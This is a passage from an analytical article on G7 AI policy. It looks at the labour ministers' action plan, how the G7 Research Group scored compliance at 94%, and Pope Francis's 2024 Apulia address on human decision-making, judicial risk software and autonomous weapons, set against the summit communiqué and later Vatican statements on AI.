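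The statement goes further than the plan in several places. Unions and employers asked governments to adopt "regulatory frameworks and policies" that keep humans in control of AI. They also wanted permanent national and local bodies in which governments, employers and unions would monitor AI and deal with problems. The ministers offered only to promote "innovative channels" for exchanging information. Unions and employers also wanted the gains from higher productivity shared fairly with workers. Even the business organisations signed this, although they did not specify what a fair share would be.

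The joint statement also welcomes the leaders' endorsement of the plan at Apulia. The leaders could only have endorsed the idea of a plan, since the ministers did not agree on its text until three months later.

The unions' separate response was more critical. Veronica Nilsson, general secretary of TUAC, the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, said in *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises* that the plan set out "a decent and fair way" to introduce AI at work. But she complained that ministers were cautious about some of the risks, including job losses, and had "avoided being specific about what they will actually do". Luc Triangle, who leads the International Trade Union Confederation, wanted workers to take part in negotiations over the introduction of AI. The plan promotes collective bargaining on AI but does not require employers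 to negotiate before they install a system.

Civil society groups feared, with good reason, that the plan would remain a declaration of intent. The ministers asked the ILO and OECD to report on progress but set no date or indicators, so it is unclear what would count as progress. Unions and employers offered to supply details of company and industry agreements on AI, which could be counted as at least a partial measure.

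A compendium of workplace practices came out in December 2025. Employers can use it to see how others have introduced AI. But to tell whether the plan has changed anything, we would need to know how common such practices are and whether they became more common after Cagliari.

### How the G7 scored 94%

The most precise-looking evidence on AI at work comes from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which checks each year whether members have kept selected summit promises. Rudolph, MacKellar and their colleagues chose 20 commitments from the Apulia summit. One was the leaders' promise to try to make AI support "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. The group scored this sentence from the summit communiqué but did not assess the 27 measures in the Cagliari plan.

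A member gets +1 for at least four "strong actions", such as funding a training programme or creating AI-related jobs. It gets 0 for one to three strong actions, or for at least four weak ones, such as attending a meeting. It gets −1 if it does less than this, acts against the commitment, or promotes AI at work without any attention to inclusion.

Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each scored +1, and France scored 0. The average across the eight members is 0.875, which the report rounds to 0.88. The researchers convert the average from a scale of −1 to +1 to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives 0.9375, or 94%.

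The 94% score is based on the number of strong actions each member took, not on the share of promises the G7 achieved or of workers who benefited. Four strong actions earn a member full marks, regardless of their size or how many people they reach. A score of 0 converts to 50%, so the G7 would have scored 50% if every member had taken just one strong action.

Some of the measures G7 members took fit the promise well. Britain offered £6.4 million in matched funding to help small and medium-sized firms in professional and business services train employees in AI. Japan expanded grants for training courses and set up a team to study how AI could help its public employment service. An American programme invested $8 million in education to build a more diverse workforce with AI skills.

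Other entries have little to do with equal opportunities at work. Canada's include C$79.1 million for a telecommunications project by Ericsson and support for companies that work on fibre-optic chips and avalanche monitoring. Italy's include meetings between Meloni and foreign leaders, and Japan's include a video about the use of AI to check the quality of tuna. The report does not number the strong actions, so a reader cannot tell which four gave a country its +1. The entries for all seven countries also list the same two G7 ministerial meetings, in July and October 2024, though attending them is rather weak evidence that a country has kept a promise made at the G7.

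France lost its point because the analysts found only a few strong actions and no significant funding or legal reform. Its record included the AI summit in Paris and a €400,000 contribution to an AI workshop in Toulon that was expected to create about 30 jobs. The United States kept its +1 even though the new administration had repealed some of the AI policies that earned it. Rudolph and MacKellar reasoned that the repeals did not directly undermine equal opportunities at work, and gave weight to an April 2025 order on AI education and apprenticeships. Their judgement is defensible, but the scoring rules allow a −1 for cancelling relevant programmes, so another analyst might have scored the United States lower.

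The method also cannot show that the Apulia promise caused any of this activity. Germany's entry, for example, counts the EU's AI Act taking effect in August 2024, although the EU had negotiated that law before the summit. The score covers only what governments did. For the British training fund, it reflects the scheme's launch and the money available, but not how many employees completed a course, whether they came from groups that usually miss out on training, or whether their jobs improved afterwards.

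## What did Pope Francis tell the G7 leaders, and did the summit follow him?

On the afternoon of 14 June 2024, Pope Francis addressed the G7 leaders at Borgo Egnazia, the resort in Apulia where Italy held the summit. He was the first pope to speak at a G7 summit. He spoke at the session on AI, which the leaders of Argentina, Brazil, India and several other invited countries also attended.

Giorgia Meloni announced Pope Francis's visit seven weeks in advance. In the announcement (Italian Government, *G7*, 2024), she promised to work for AI that is "human-centred and human-controlled". She wanted the other leaders to hear about the Vatican's work on AI ethics, and predicted that Francis would make "a decisive contribution" to a framework for AI. According to The Philippine Star's *Pope Francis raises alarm about AI* (2024), she invited the pope, the king of Jordan, India's prime minister and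 others partly to show that the G7 was not an exclusive club.

The Vatican work she had in mind was the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge launched in 2020 by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis to Attend G7 Summit to Speak on Artificial Intelligence* lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed it, according to White (2024), the National Catholic Reporter's Vatican correspondent. Francis called this approach "algor-ethics". He argued that people who cannot agree on a single set of values can still agree on principles for resolving particular conflicts. That is plausible, but most companies will find it easier to endorse a principle such as reliability than to agree on what it requires.

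Francis spoke for about 20 minutes. Because speakers had a time limit, he read only part of his five-page text, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024), a Catholic News Service report published by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). The full text went into the official record, and the Holy See Press Office published it in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

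### From flint knives to autonomous weapons

Francis began by describing AI as a tool, so the good or harm it does depends on how people use it. He said our ancestors used flint knives both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other. But he considered AI a special kind of tool because, unlike a knife, it can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow it, choose how to reach a goal without human input. He added that neither users nor programmers would fully control the most advanced systems.

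He then distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine chooses by selecting one of several options using fixed criteria or statistics. People can also decide, which for Francis means weighing what matters in a situation and considering the consequences for others. He connected this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom, and with the wisdom of the Bible. Because machines lack this ability, he concluded that decisions about people's lives must stay with people, and that "human dignity itself depends on it".

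Francis accepted that machines would make choices in most fields, provided that people kept proper control over them. He was stricter about weapons, saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He wanted governments to commit to greater human control over lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets by themselves, and ultimately to ban their use.

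Francis also rejected the idea that algorithms are objective. Their answers depend on the data people give them and how people organise it. He said that every technology lets some people do things while preventing others, and carries the worldview of its inventors. He mentioned the few countries that have the best chips and already dominate the use of AI. This was one of his more pointed remarks, because most of the leaders present governed countries that benefit from such advantages.

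Francis ended by addressing the leaders directly. He said that everyone has a duty to use AI well, but that politicians have to create the conditions that make this possible. He asked for a "healthy politics" that looks beyond immediate interests to the long-term common good.

### Who decides when software advises a judge?

Francis's most detailed example was software that predicts whether a prisoner will commit the same crime again, to help judges decide whether the prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. It uses the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment, and may also draw on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. Catholic News Service attributes this passage to his written text, so he may not have read it aloud.

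Suppose a man has served half his sentence for burglary and asks to go home. The software compares him with earlier prisoners and finds that 40% of those with similar records reoffended. The court's limit is 30%, so the software recommends that he stay in prison.

Several things may have gone wrong by the time the judge sees that recommendation. If police patrolled the man's neighbourhood more heavily than others, they caught more of the burglars who lived there, so he looks riskier than someone elsewhere who behaves the same way. An old parking fine may count against him because people with unpaid fines reoffend more often on average, perhaps only because they are poor. The 40% describes a group, so it cannot show whether he is one of the 40 or one of the 60. If he gave up drinking last year and nobody recorded it, the software cannot take that into account. Francis made a similar point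 when he said that people "are capable of surprising us by their actions".

The 30% limit supports his distinction better than the prediction does. Data cannot determine how much risk the public should accept so that prisoners can go home, so a person has to decide. But an official or a software supplier may have made that decision years earlier, and the judge may not know there was a decision to make.

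Francis did not compare the software with judges working without it. They also predict who will reoffend, and their prejudices are harder to inspect than a list of categories. Whether the software makes matters worse depends on how well judges do without it, and he offered no evidence on that.

The distinction between choosing and deciding is hard to apply when a judge routinely accepts the machine's advice. A judge with 30 applications in a day might follow the software in 29 of them, but would formally have decided all 30. Francis warned that such software can in practice have the last word on someone's future, but his distinction gives a court no way to tell when this has happened. The rate of agreement alone can't show it, because a sensible judge would usually follow good advice.

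A court could ask judges to write down a provisional view before they see the machine's score, then record how often they change it and why. It could also include some deliberately flawed recommendations in training exercises. If judges nearly always switch to the machine's answer, or fail to notice the flaws, its output in practice determines what happens to the prisoner.

Accountability is also a reason to keep a judge in charge, and a firmer one than Francis's claim that people decide "in their hearts". A prisoner can demand reasons from a judge and appeal against them, and a judge who does the job badly can be held responsible. This argument would hold even if software became wiser than most judges. It fails only if the judge stops exercising any judgement, because the person held responsible for the decision would not really have made it.

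### Does generative AI create anything new?

Another of Francis's premises looks weaker now than it did in 2024. He said that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is "not really 'generative'". In his account, it searches large amounts of data and repeats the ideas it finds in an appealing form, but develops no new analyses or concepts.

This description was inaccurate even in 2024. A language model learns patterns from its training text and uses them to produce new text piece by piece. It does not normally look up passages and stitch them together, although some products add a search engine. Still, many of the essays students were handing in at the time probably contained little more than familiar ideas in tidy prose.

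The claim is now false. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had tried to settle for more than 20 years. The result implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discussed the proof in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction is completely new. Even if the AI only combined existing mathematics in a new way, human mathematicians do the same, and nobody concludes that they create nothing.

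Most of the address does not depend on the claim that AI is unoriginal. A student who submits a machine's essay has still missed the chance to think, and a better essay makes that harder for a teacher to notice. The worry about repeated errors partly holds, because a computer can check every step of the Unique Games proof but cannot check an essay on the causes of a war in the same way. The arguments about judges and weapons also hold if AI can be original. They are weaker if they rest on machines being incapable of good judgement, which is another reason to base them on who is accountable for a decision.

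Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, has since made a different claim, that algorithms lack the "spark of humanity." Mathematics cannot refute this, and it is hard to see what could. Four days before the proof appeared, *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"* (Scribner, 2026) reported the claim, along with the pope's call for the Church and artists to join forces to protect humanity.

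### The communiqué and where its wording came from

The leaders published their communiqué on the day of the speech. Its overlap with the address is real but uneven.

| Subject | Francis | The leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | More human control, and ultimately a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons | A framework for responsible military AI, with no ban |
| Courts | People must keep control of decisions about a person's future | AI must not interfere with judges' decisions or independence |
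| Governance | Shared ethical principles and politics for the common good | Compatible rules and closer work among national AI institutes |
| Inequality | AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries | Work to close digital divides, including through the AI Hub |

The summit differed most from Francis on weapons. In the communiqué, the G7 leaders encouraged more countries to endorse a political declaration on responsible military AI, so that its use would comply with international law. The United States had launched that declaration in February 2023 at a summit in the Netherlands, according to the Global Solutions Initiative (2024). A weapon that selected and killed its own targets could meet the leaders' standard if it distinguished soldiers from civilians well enough, but Francis's standard ruled it out however accurate it was. White noted that the United States had no law against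 developing or using such weapons, which made a G7 ban unlikely whatever the pope said. Civil society groups had also wanted more, and in April C7 (2024), their forum for dealing with the G7, asked members to expand treaties on new military technologies, including AI.

The leaders came much closer to Francis on courts, but they did not explain what would count as interference. Judges who may ignore a risk score keep their formal power, even if they rarely ignore it. The EU's justice ministers were more specific at an informal meeting in Budapest that July. Agence Europe's *Member State ministers are ready to work towards better use of AI* reports that they agreed to limit AI in the courts to tasks such as translation, research, case management and document analysis, which are all rather different from predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend.

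On governance, the leaders promised to share good practice and consult each other more often as their rules developed. They also wanted closer coordination among their AI institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced systems, so that members would understand risks in similar ways and help to write international standards. In the communiqué, they also requested an action plan on AI at work and promised a brand for the Code of Conduct. Francis had gone further than these practical steps before the summit. His peace message for January 2024 called for a binding international treaty on AI. He did not explicitly repeat that call in Apulia, and the leaders did not propose a treaty.

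The shared date is not evidence that the speech shaped the leaders' text. *Pope Francis becomes first pontiff to address G7 summit* (Winfield and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press report, was quoting the final wording by shortly after nine that evening in Italy, about six hours after the session began. Leaders could have changed a sentence in that time, but the relevant passages had older origins. The best evidence is the clause on courts. On 10 May, five weeks before the speech, justice ministers agreed in the G7's *Venice Declaration* (2024) that AI "must not interfere with the decision-making power of judges or judicial independence". The leaders changed only one word of this clause, "or" to "nor". On governance, they reused the Trento ministers' wording on differences between members' policies. The declaration on military AI was already 16 months old.

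This evidence does not rule out earlier influence by the Vatican. Italy was drafting the texts, Meloni admired the Rome Call, and the Vatican's views had been public for years. Meloni announced the pope's visit two weeks before the Venice meeting. But no published draft or insider account shows that the Vatican changed any particular passage, and the Vatican's most distinctive ideas are missing from the communiqué's section on AI. That section includes "human-centered" but not "human-controlled", the other half of Meloni's phrase from April, and it does not mention the Rome Call. In the preamble, the leaders thanked Francis "for his contribution" without saying what it was.

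Winfield and Chan were more generous, judging that the final statement "largely reflected his concerns". That is fair on jobs and inequality but not on weapons. They also thought Francis was in some ways "preaching to the converted", since G7 members were already working on AI rules. The noisy room fell silent when he arrived, and John Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group, called him "a very special kind of a celebrity". Kirton compared the occasion with the 2005 summit at Gleneagles, where leaders cancelled $40 billion of debt owed by 18 poor countries. But the Live 8 concert before that summit had drawn more than a million people, and Winfield and Chan saw no such popular pressure in Apulia.

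### The Vatican on AI since the summit

In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI approved by Francis, who died that April. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and restates his call to ban the use of autonomous weapons.

Leo XIV has given the subject more prominence by devoting his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates its signing to 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo addressed the conditions of industrial workers. In the new letter, Leo XIV called for robust regulation and asked developers to put the common good before profit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first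 encyclical* (2026) compared the importance of AI for Leo's papacy with that of climate change for Francis's.

The Vatican has also kept talking to the companies it wants governments to regulate. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) traces such contacts back nearly a decade, to meetings between Church leaders and Silicon Valley executives. These meetings presumably help the Vatican understand the technology, but they also give companies a chance to look responsible. In July, Leo told a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva that the Holy See was open to dialogue (Catholic Culture, *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes*).

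Pope Leo XIV's tone has varied with the audience. In August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination (Gioino, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, 2026). A month later, on a flight back to Rome, he told journalists that he could still "sleep at night", but that nobody should dismiss warnings about the dangers to humanity (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026).

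Leo made his most concrete request on 30 October 2026, at a Vatican meeting with AI researchers. He repeated that machines must not make life-or-death decisions and added that they should have no legal status. But he thought the ethical principles were already clear enough. According to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), he said the "most urgent" task was to find international institutions that could put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people harmed by AI. The G7's reporting framework provides some shared standards, but no independent oversight or remedies.
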